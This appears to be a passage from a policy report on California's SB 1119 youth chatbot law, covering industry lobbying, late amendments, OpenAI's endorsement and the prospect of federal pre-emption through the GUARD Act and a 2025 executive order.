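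The coalition kept its position through the summer. In June the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote that it still opposed AB 2023 unless amended, and the July analysis of SB 1119 records the same stance. Legislators went on to make several changes that the industry wanted:

- They replaced yearly risk assessments with one before each new or substantially modified release.
- They dropped a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which the coalition had called subjective, in favour of more specific rules, such as the one on excessive flattery.
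- They removed punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate a victim.
- They repealed SB 243's special duties to minors, including the break reminders that TechNet said overlapped with the new bill.

Like the business groups, Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had recommended audits every two years instead of every year. TechNet opposed outside audits altogether and called the one-hour and two-hour limits inappropriate for a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork, but the final law kept both. TechNet also objected to a ban on push notifications at night and during school, and the law turns them off by default at all hours.

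### The last two weeks and OpenAI's support

On 17 August legislators added a general duty to the bill, requiring operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of serious harm to a minor. On 28 August they removed it, along with punitive damages and the requirement to send every full audit report to the attorney general. Dropping the general duty was a large concession, because such a duty can cover dangers that nobody thought to list.

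Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about the bill that week, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relied on Politico's reporting. A person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. OpenAI told Politico that the governor had talked to a wide variety of people. The report does not connect Altman with any particular amendment, though the timing suggests he may have influenced the changes. These changes helped every large operator, including Google.

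OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" in a letter of support to Newsom dated the same day as the amendments. The June version of the bill would have required operators to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them. The final law has no such rule, and it lets users aged 16 and 17 return to stored conversations as long as the operator doesn't use them to build lasting profiles.

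OpenAI published its position on 31 August, the day the legislature passed the bill. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, endorsed the age checks, risk assessments, outside audits, parental tools and limits on targeted advertising in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*. She noted that the newly launched ChatGPT for Teens already had automatic protections for users under 18, including rules against romantic engagement and against claiming to be human.

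Google had made much the same case in Hawaii and Nebraska, and a company gives up little by supporting rules it already follows. But OpenAI also endorsed audits, which TechNet had resisted. No bill that Google is known to have supported included them. O'Leary did not mention the daily time limit in her list of provisions, and she wrote that further study could "help improve key provisions", so OpenAI may ask for changes before July 2027.

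### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Some federal statutes set a minimum and let states go further. Others forbid states to regulate the subject at all, or to add anything to the federal rules. Even without an explicit pre-emption clause, federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both.

Most of what SB 1119 adds would survive a federal law that set only minimum requirements. A federal law that barred states from adding requirements could override SB 1119's provisions on audits, time limits and private lawsuits, along with much of Colorado's law. The clauses on state law in the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act, the two federal bills most often discussed, could therefore matter as much to Californians as the bills' protections.

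Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. It would restrict minors' access more than SB 1119, which lets children use companion chatbots within limits. Newsom cited a similar outcome as his reason for vetoing AB 1064. An operator could obey both the GUARD Act and SB 1119 by excluding minors, so the two would not necessarily conflict, but California's rules for child users would then have little left to regulate.

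The Trump administration's exception for child safety appears in a December 2025 executive order. The order told officials to draft legislation that would override state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, but not state child-safety protections. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. It also set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court, but the exception was written for the proposed legislation, not for those lawsuits.

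The exception's reach would depend on how Congress worded it. A law that protects children may also cover adults. Nebraska's and Colorado's crisis protocols apply to users of any age, and SB 1119 applies children's settings to all users if an operator doesn't check ages. A company could argue that a narrow exception preserved only the duties owed to minors.

Federal courts could also block SB 1119. California's 2022 law on designing online services for children has spent years in litigation, and the Assembly's judiciary committee acknowledged that courts had put some of the state's earlier efforts on hold. Legislators made SB 1119 severable so that if a judge struck down the rule on flattery, for example, the time limits could remain.

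The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that OpenAI endorsed four California bills and called on Congress to set mandatory national rules for advanced AI. In its Hawaii testimony, Google had also complained about a patchwork of state laws, but it asked the state to match California and New York and did not ask for a federal law. If Congress left the subject to the states, similar laws across states would give Google much of the uniformity that federal pre-emption would.
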